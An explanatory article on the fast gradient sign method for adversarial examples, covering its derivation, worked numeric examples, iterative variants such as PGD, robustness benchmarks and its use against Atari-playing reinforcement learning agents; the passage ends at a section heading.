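# The fast gradient sign method and its use against reinforcement learning agents that act on images

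## What is an adversarial example, and what does an agent that acts on images compute?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a small change to a neural network's input that pushes the network towards a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) for networks that label images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied it to programs that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and the programs' scores fell sharply under changes too small to see.

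An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. The change is called the perturbation, written η, so an original input x becomes x + η. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion attacks, which target a trained model in deployment, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training. An attacker who uses FGSM changes only the network's input, not the network.

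### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale image, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, which add up to 1. Between the two lie layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer yields a raw score $z_k$ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

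$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To train the network, its designers need a number for how wrong it is on a given image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image x with correct label y is

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

where θ stands for all the weights together. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3.

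A gradient is a list of rates: how fast the loss changes as each of some set of numbers changes. The loss depends on the weights and on the image, so it has a gradient for each, and a toy case shows how they differ. Take a classifier with three weights, w = (2, −1, 3), which looks at three-pixel images and gives class A the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$, the two-class form of softmax. The image x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) gives w·x = 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 1, hence p = 0.73. Suppose that A is the right answer. The two gradients are then

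$$\nabla_w J = (p-1)\,x = (-0.05,\ -0.16,\ -0.11)$$

$$\nabla_x J = (p-1)\,w = (-0.54,\ 0.27,\ -0.81)$$

Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. It holds the image fixed and moves each weight slightly against its rate, which here means raising all three, and the loss goes down. An attacker holds the weights fixed and moves each pixel along its rate. Here that means darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second, which raises the loss and lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. In a deep network, both gradients depend on the weights and the image in a more complicated way, but training still changes the weights and the attacker still changes the image. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm that works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient for training, also computes the input gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow and colleagues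 note. From here on, "loss gradient" means the gradient with respect to the input, and FGSM keeps only the signs of its entries.

### The size of a perturbation

Without some limit on η an attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. The limit usually takes the form of a norm, a single number for the size of a list. Three norms matter here. For the three-pixel perturbation η = (0.01, −0.02, 0.02):

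- the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05;
- the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √0.0009 = 0.03;
- the L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.02.

The perturbation η = (0.05, 0, 0) changes only one pixel. Its L1 norm is again 0.05, but its L-infinity norm rises from 0.02 to 0.05. An L1 bound therefore lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few important pixels. An L-infinity bound, written ε, lets the attacker change every pixel at once, but none by more than ε. The original form of FGSM uses the L-infinity bound.

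Goodfellow and colleagues justify that choice by the limited precision of digital images, which often store each value in 8 bits. This allows 256 levels of brightness and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, about 0.004. If every entry of η is below the precision of the sensor, a classifier should not respond differently to x and x + η. This argument applies only to very small ε. At larger sizes, none of the three norms matches what a person notices. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but the change can be large in all three norms.

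### The discovery of 2013

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep image classifiers in 2013. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for a small perturbation that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. The "box" is the permitted pixel range. The search was slow because it had to run the network repeatedly for each image.

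The search worked reliably. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. More surprisingly, the same altered image often fooled other classifiers that had different architectures or were trained on different images. When a perturbation computed on one network also fools another, this is called transfer. Training a network on its own adversarial examples looked like a promising remedy, but according to Goodfellow and colleagues it was impractical as long as each example required a computationally intensive optimisation inside the training loop.

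Researchers did not know why adversarial examples existed. Goodfellow and colleagues report the guesses of the time, which were extreme nonlinearity in deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation and too little averaging over several models. The network's function might change so sharply between its training images that small regions of wrong answers lie right beside correct ones. A network that had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidents of its training data, would have more of these regions. This explanation fits poorly with transfer, because the accidents, and therefore the regions, should differ from one training set to the next.

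Transfer also affects what an attacker needs. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute the loss gradient directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. NIST describes black-box attackers who query the model and use the labels or confidence values it returns, whereas those of Huang and colleagues send no queries. They train their own network on the same task, compute perturbations on it, and rely on those perturbations transferring to the target.

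### An agent that plays Pong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. For example, an agent can learn to play Pong, an Atari table tennis game. Each player moves a paddle up and down one edge of the screen. A player who misses the ball loses the point, and the first to reach 21 wins.

At each step of Pong, the agent receives an observation, which is the picture on the screen. It chooses an action, which is to move the paddle up, move it down or leave it still. It then receives a reward equal to the change in the score, which is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode, which in Pong is one game, so the return ranges from −21 to 21. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues,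 2013) reports an average return of −20.4 for random play, −3 for an expert human and 20 for its trained agent.

During training the agent maximises a discounted version of the return,

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'},$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step t′, T is the last step and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point lost fifty steps from now counts as −0.61. Rewards arrive late, and the formula passes some of the blame for a lost point back to the moves that led up to it.

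The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A neural network policy that outputs probabilities has the same form as an image classifier, with "up" and "down" in place of "cat" and "dog", so it also has a gradient with respect to its input. But the images have no labels for the correct action, so an attacker who wants to increase a loss must first decide what to treat as the correct answer.

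The emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, stores the true state of the game in its memory, including the position and speed of the ball. The agent never reads that memory. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, treats the general case as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model that distinguishes states from observations. An attack on the agent's input, called an observation perturbation, changes the picture that reaches the agent but not the ball's position in the game.

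A single picture also doesn't show which way the ball is moving, which every player needs to know. The standard Atari input therefore stacks several pictures. The console produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels, sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues convert each frame to greyscale, shrink it to 110 by 84 and crop it to an 84-by-84 square around the playing area. They feed the network the last four pictures together. Huang and colleagues use the same format with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The input is then a list of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Two textbooks, *Learning to Play* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teach this form of input.

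The agent usually acts only on every fourth frame and repeats its action in between. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) works out that the four pictures then span sixteen frames of play, about a quarter of a second. (In Space Invaders Mnih and colleagues had to act on every third frame, because at every fourth the blinking lasers vanished from the agent's view.)

With this many inputs, the three norms can give very different values for the same change. Changing each of the 28,224 numbers by 0.001 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The L2 norm of that change is 0.168, and its L1 norm is 28.2, about what you would get from turning 28 pixels from black to white.

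### Three ways to learn a policy

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms, which differ in what the network learns to output.

DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, learns Q-values: for each action, an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking it now. Training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next step. The agent plays the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy is deterministic and the same input always produces the same move. (When Mnih and colleagues measured scores, they mixed in a random action 5% of the time.)

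*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Several copies of the agent play in parallel and train a shared network, which learns both a softmax distribution over actions and an estimate of the future reward expected from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than that estimate. The policy is stochastic because the agent samples each action from the distribution, and a term in the training objective discourages it from settling on one action too early.

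Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) also learns a stochastic policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) run the current policy, estimate from the results which actions led to more reward, and make those actions more probable. Because too large an update can ruin a working policy, they limit the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy and the new one. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Their agents scored 20.9 in Pong, but each of the two variants was trained only once.

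All three policies are functions from 28,224 numbers to a choice of action, and at any single step an attacker faces much the same problem as with a classifier. Over a whole game the problem changes, because each action goes into the emulator and alters the state of the game, which affects the pictures the agent sees later. A wrong move in Pong leaves the paddle in a different place in the pictures that follow, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next.

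This can help or hinder the attacker. If the ball is travelling away from the agent, a wrong move may do no harm, since there is time to bring the paddle back. The same move just before the ball arrives loses a point. A run of errors may also lead the agent into situations it rarely met in training, where its policy could be poor even on clean images. Mnih and colleagues observed a related effect during training, where small changes to a policy's weights produced large changes in which states the agent visited. The share of wrong moves that an attack causes therefore doesn't reliably predict how much return the agent loses.

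## How does the fast gradient sign method compute its perturbation?

An attacker who has a network's weights, an input x and its label y wants the perturbation that raises the loss most without leaving the L-infinity box:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)$$

No simple formula gives the best perturbation for a deep network, and the optimiser used in 2013 was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues instead replaced the loss with a linear function that approximates it near x, because the best perturbation for a linear function can be written in one line.

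### From the loss to the signs of its gradient

Let g stand for the loss gradient ∇x J(θ, x, y), with one entry $g_i$ for each input value. The first-order Taylor approximation treats each of these rates as constant over the small distance the attacker may move:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \;\approx\; J(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\eta \;=\; J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on η, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. The bound limits each $\eta_i$ to the range from −ε to ε regardless of the other entries, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately.

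If $g_i$ is positive, the product $g_i\eta_i$ is largest at $\eta_i = \varepsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\eta_i = -\varepsilon$. Either choice adds ε|g_i| to the sum. If $g_i$ is zero, the choice makes no difference to the approximation, and Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, adopt the convention sign(0) = 0, which leaves that pixel alone. Put together, the choices give the method its formula and the approximation gives the expected rise in the loss:

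$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)), \qquad \text{predicted rise} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The sizes of the gradient's entries do not affect η. A pixel whose entry is 0.001 changes by the same amount as one whose entry is 10. The sizes affect only how much the step raises the loss. The method is called "fast" because it takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

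*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the increase in loss from this step falls short of the largest possible increase by an amount of order ε². When ε halves, the predicted increase also halves, but the bound on the error drops to a quarter. The proof describes what happens as ε shrinks. At any particular ε, the shortfall depends on how sharply the loss curves around the image, so experiments are needed to determine whether deep networks are close enough to linear for the step to work.

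### A logistic model worked through

For example, a logistic model with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = 0 might sort images into two classes, +1 and −1. For an image x, it computes a score s = w·x + b and gives class +1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so it predicts +1 when the score is positive. The image x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) has the true label +1. Its score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.67, so the model classifies it correctly.

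The loss for this label is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is −(1 − 0.67)w, or about −0.33w. With ε = 0.25 the attack runs as follows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Loss gradient g | −0.66 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Perturbation η | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| New value x + η | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| After clipping at zero | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 |

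The new score is 0.5 − 0.65 − 0.025 = −0.175, so the model now outputs −1. The score fell by 0.875, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights (0.25 × 3.5). MIT lecture notes derive this result for linear models in general. The perturbation also pushed the third pixel below zero, the value for black. Clipping that pixel to zero brings the score to −0.15, so the model still outputs −1.

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.25 × 1.16 = 0.29. Without clipping, it rises by 0.38, from 0.40 to 0.78, because the logistic loss curves upwards. The perturbation is still the best one in the box. The loss rises whenever the score falls, so the image with the highest loss is the one with the lowest score. The score is a linear function of the pixels, so the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of the same w at every image, and its signs never change.

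Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. No other perturbation within that bound could have increased the model's loss more on any of the images.

In a deep network, the gradient's sign may flip for some pixels on the way from x to the corner of the box, and those pixels then move in the wrong direction. FGSM can't correct this because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

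### The same step under other norms

With a different limit on η the linear problem still has a closed solution. Hölder's inequality bounds the dot product,

$$g\cdot\eta \;\le\; \|g\|_q\,\|\eta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

so an attacker with an Lp budget of ε can raise the linear approximation by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$. The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The dual of L-infinity is L1, which is why the L1 norm appeared above, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves the rule and gives the steps that reach the bound:

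- Under an L2 limit, $\eta = \varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. Each pixel moves in proportion to its rate, so the sizes of the entries now matter.
- Under an L1 limit, the attacker spends the whole budget on the pixel with the largest |g_i|, in the direction of that entry's sign.

A change of ε in each of d inputs has an L∞ norm of ε, an L2 norm of ε√d and an L1 norm of εd, so the three budgets need different sizes to be comparable. Huang and colleagues therefore set their L2 and L1 budgets to ε√d and εd. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the same scaling for any Lp norm, $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$.

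In the worked example d is 3, so the L2 perturbation can have a norm of at most 0.43 and the L1 perturbation at most 0.75. The L2 perturbation lowers the score to −0.29. For the L1 perturbation, Huang and colleagues change the most influential pixel as far as its range allows, then move on to the next. The attacker can darken the first pixel by only 0.5, so the remaining 0.25 is used to brighten the second. Together these changes lower the score to −0.55.

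The L1 attacker does the most harm and the L-infinity attacker the least, and for a linear model this order never reverses. The box of half-width ε lies inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d, which lies inside the L1 ball of radius εd, so every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker is also available to the other two. Comparing the attacks at these "matched" budgets favours the L1 attack because of this geometry, not because of any special weakness in the network.

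### Clipping, pixel scale and the choice of label

Four practical details change what an attack with a given ε amounts to.

An image file can't hold a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 255, as well as to within ε of its original value. Clipping to the valid range is optional, and off by default, in cleverhans, a widely used collection of attacks (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2018). For a linear model, the clipped step is still the best one available, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss.

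The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale. Kurakin and colleagues measure ε in brightness levels from 0 to 255, so their ε = 8 is 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks then shift and rescale their inputs before the first layer, so the same perturbation has a different ε if it is measured after that step.

The formula needs a label, and an attacker may not have the true one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend using the label to which the network assigns the highest probability, though their reason was that a network trained on FGSM examples can otherwise learn to recover the true label from the perturbation. The predicted and true labels give the same η when the network classifies the clean image correctly. If the network misclassifies it, using the predicted label pushes the image away from the wrong answer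 and may even correct the mistake. Huang and colleagues likewise treat a game-playing agent's preferred action as the correct label.

Finally, an attacker may want a particular wrong answer. The targeted version puts the desired label into the loss and moves downhill:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}}))$$

With two classes, as in the worked example, the step towards −1 is identical to the step away from +1. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, the choice between them matters a good deal. Kurakin and colleagues observe that an untargeted attack may only make the network misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. They therefore target the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which can make it classify a dog as an aeroplane.

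### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on three image collections, and the sizes of the perturbations differ widely.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the method with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

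A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white and is easily visible. The argument from sensor precision, which justified the L-infinity bound for very small ε, therefore doesn't apply. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argue that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so a good classifier should tolerate changes of this size, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This standard is fair for digits but not for photographs, where intermediate shades carry information.

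On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images altered with ε set to 0.1. It gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had left the pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the perturbation was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled an ImageNet photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a step of ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, this is the smallest step of an 8-bit image, too small for anyone to see. One picture can't show how common such errors are, but two years later Kurakin and colleagues measured the error rate for Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. With ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels, FGSM raised the error rate from about 22%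 on clean images to between 63% and 69%.

### Several small steps instead of one

A larger ε does not always make the attack much more effective. In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues on physical examples, the accuracy of Inception v3 roughly halved at the smallest ε and then stayed level up to ε = 32. It fell towards zero only at around ε = 128, where the perturbation had made the images unrecognisable to people too. The single step always changes nearly every pixel by ε, and the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

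FGSM can lower the loss instead of raising it, as a toy case shows. Suppose changing a single pixel by η changes the loss by η − 6η². At η = 0 the slope is +1, so FGSM with ε = 0.25 raises the pixel by 0.25. The loss then changes by 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, which means the attack has made the network's answer better. The maximum is at η = 0.083, well within the limit of 0.25. An attacker who moved by 0.0625 and then measured the slope again would be close to the maximum after one step.

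Kurakin and colleagues called their remedy the basic iterative method. It repeats the sign step with a small step size α, computes a fresh gradient each time, and clips the result back into the box:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right), \qquad x^0 = x$$

The iterative attack moved each pixel by one brightness level per step. It took slightly more steps than needed to reach ε, the maximum change allowed per pixel, with ten steps for ε = 8 and twenty for ε = 16.

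Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard constrained optimisation method. "Projection" means moving to the nearest permitted point, which for an L-infinity box is the clipping just described. The method is called "descent" because it minimises the negative loss, which is the same as maximising the loss. They also started each run from a random point in the box. With a single step of size ε from the original image, the procedure reduces to FGSM. For the logistic model above, extra steps do not help, because the gradient's signs never change and every run ends in the same corner.

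The random start lets the attacker search from several points around an image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all close together although the end points were far apart. Some of the successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient could have found them. The researchers conjectured from the similar final losses that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

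What the extra steps buy depends on the target network and on the goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* allows a comparison on an ordinary Inception v3, which labelled about 78% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under three attacks was:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
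| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

FGSM left 31% to 37% of the images correctly labelled. Repeating the step with an untargeted loss lowered that by only a few percentage points, while repeating it with a distant target class caused nearly all the images to be misclassified. Kurakin and colleagues say this last attack succeeds in more than 99% of cases, but it did so only at ε = 16.

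FGSM's single step falls further short of multi-step attacks when the network has been trained to resist attack. An ordinary MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, so further steps could gain little. A second network, trained on PGD examples, scored 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD reduced its accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. FGSM therefore caused about a third of the accuracy loss caused by the strongest of these attacks, using one two-thousandth as many gradients. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 levels, a network trained in the same way scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

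Extra steps take more computing time. Kurakin and colleagues also found that multi-step examples transfer somewhat less well to other networks than single-step ones, and they concluded that a single step suits a black-box attacker better.

### FGSM in robustness tests of 2025 and 2026

Because any successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed where FGSM fails, testing with FGSM alone can overstate a network's robustness but cannot understate it. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, even though an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label.

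The overstatement can be large under gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. If the loss is nearly flat around the training images, or jagged on a very small scale, the signs of its gradient are useless to an attacker, but harmful perturbations may still lie within the box. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many defences scored well because of such effects, and stronger attacks later broke them.

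The standard test today is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one untargeted and one targeted. The third, also targeted, searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard tool. Testing with PGD alone turned out not to be enough. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recalls that many well-regarded models did significantly worse under AutoAttack.

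PGD is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack. Durgule describes a typical setup that starts from a uniformly random point, takes twenty steps of size ε/4 with projection and clipping after each, and uses three restarts, counting only the worst result for each image.

FGSM is still used alongside these as a first test that takes little compute. PyTorch, the machine-learning library, uses it in its official tutorial on adversarial examples. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small study meant for students to reproduce, runs both FGSM and PGD to avoid relying on one attack. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) includes it among six attacks on networks trained with distilled data, small synthetic substitutes for a full training set. At ε = 2/255, FGSM lowered accuracy almost as much as PGD. One such network,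 tested on a subset of ImageNet, scored 67.6% on clean images, 25.2% under FGSM and 20.6% under PGD.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test of medical classifiers and calls it the most widely used evaluation method in the literature. The study combines FGSM with other kinds of attack into a single security score and warns that FGSM alone is an incomplete test. Its "hardened" classifiers had trained on FGSM perturbations, so their better resistance to FGSM is little evidence of how well they would resist PGD.

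## Why can one small step fool a deep network?

FGSM is exact for a linear model, but its derivation doesn't guarantee that it will work against a deep network. Even so, a single step made a deep maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this happens because a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when every input changes a little, and deep networks, despite their nonlinear units, are close enough to linear to behave the same way.

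### How small changes add up

As in the logistic example, a sign perturbation shifts the output w·x of a single linear unit by ε times the L1 norm of its weights. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift is

$$w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The bound ε applies to each input separately and stays the same as n grows. For a given m, an attacker can therefore produce ten times the shift in an image with ten times as many pixels, without changing any single pixel more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, which hides a message in an ordinary picture. The unit's output follows the pattern that matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

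In real networks, however, m depends on n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that designers usually draw a unit's starting weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. Larger weights would make the signals grow from layer to layer, and smaller ones would make them shrink. A variance of 1/n gives weights of typical size 1/√n, so the shift εmn becomes ε√n. An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs, 36 times as many as the 784 of an MNIST digit, so its shift is 6 times as large, instead of the 36 times it would be if m were fixed.

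Random noise of the same size does very little to such a unit. Suppose that a coin toss decides, for each input separately, whether it rises or falls by ε. The terms of w·η then have random signs and largely cancel. Their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which for weights of size 1/√n is simply ε. At ε = 0.1 the two perturbations compare as follows:

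| Inputs | Size of each weight | Shift from the sign perturbation | Typical shift from random ±ε noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 1/28 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 28,224 (four Atari frames) | 1/168 | 16.8 | 0.1 |

If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, and the pixels lie between 0 and 1, the unit's output on a clean image is typically smaller than 1. The noise rarely changes the output's sign, but the sign perturbation swamps the output. Noise could match the sign perturbation only by getting every sign right, and the probability of that is about 1 in $10^{236}$ for 784 inputs. Shifting the output by 1 requires an ε of 0.036 on the digit but only 0.006 on the Atari input, which is about one and a half brightness levels of an 8-bit image.

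These figures assume weights of equal size, which is the attacker's best case. If only k of the weights differ from zero and the unit keeps the same overall scale, the shift falls to ε√k. A unit that relies on 16 pixels shifts by 0.4 at ε = 0.1, whatever the image size.

### From one unit to a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to deep networks. The units in these networks are not linear, but designers choose ones that are close to linear because they are easier to train. The sigmoid unit, an older design, squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only about 0.007 at an input of 5. At an input of 5, the unit passes almost no gradient back to the layers before it, so those layers hardly learn. Designers therefore tune sigmoid networks to keep the inputs to these units mostly near 0, where the curve is almost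 straight.

Later designs are even closer to linear. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces. A maxout unit is also piecewise linear. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes sequences and carries its memory forward mainly by addition, which keeps gradients from vanishing over many steps.

The output of a ReLU network changes exactly linearly with a perturbation as long as the perturbation switches no ReLU on or off. If it switches a few units out of thousands, the slope should change only a little. On this view, the near-linearity that makes a network easy to train also makes it easy to attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between ease of training and resistance to attack.

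Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the ε√n rule from a single unit to deep ReLU networks at initialisation, that is, just before training begins. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if it runs through a unit that is off. Take a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h units and a single output. The standard initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. Of the h paths that start at a pixel, about half are off, so the mean square of the gradient entry is

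$$\frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{h} = \frac{2}{n}.$$

The width h cancels, and the widths of further layers cancel in the same way. Each entry of the gradient is therefore typically of order 1/√n, so the gradient's L1 norm is of order √n. To first order, FGSM raises the loss by an amount proportional to ε√n, as it did for the single unit.

The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of their layout. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assume that the weights have zero mean, are independent between layers and are uncorrelated within a unit. They also assume that each ReLU blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights, which is a good approximation at the start of training. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add shortcut connections between layers. Average pooling, which averages neighbouring values, makes the gradients smaller than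 the rule predicts.

The weights are no longer independent after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured trained networks. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and multi-step attacks with the same ε succeeded more often on the larger images. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size.

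The copied pixels carry no new information. A network that averaged each block back to a single pixel would have been no easier to fool at 256 pixels per side than at 32. Ordinary training did not lead the networks to do this, but training on PGD examples pushed them towards it. With strong enough PGD training, image size no longer affected how easily the networks were fooled, though they lost some accuracy.

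In another experiment, which bears more directly on linearity, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with different methods and ran a multi-step attack on them with ε at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's loss gradient predicted almost exactly how often the attack succeeded, whatever the training method. If the curvature of the loss had mattered much at this scale, the attack's success rate should have varied more between networks with gradients of the same average size.

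In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to sizes between 64 and 400 pixels per side, so the larger images contained real detail instead of copied pixels. They trained 192 networks, each at one size, and measured the mean squared change per pixel that a multi-step attack needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell about sixfold for the most robust networks on photographs of food, and more than twentyfold on a collection of AI-generated images.

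The square-root rule predicts that the squared change needed per pixel falls 39-fold, because the change itself shrinks like 1/√n. For undefended networks on the same two collections, the fall ranged from about 6.5-fold to about 130-fold. Larger images are thus easier to attack in practice, but how much easier depends on the network and the task. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the networks' architecture or the geometry of the data is responsible.

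### The evidence of 2014

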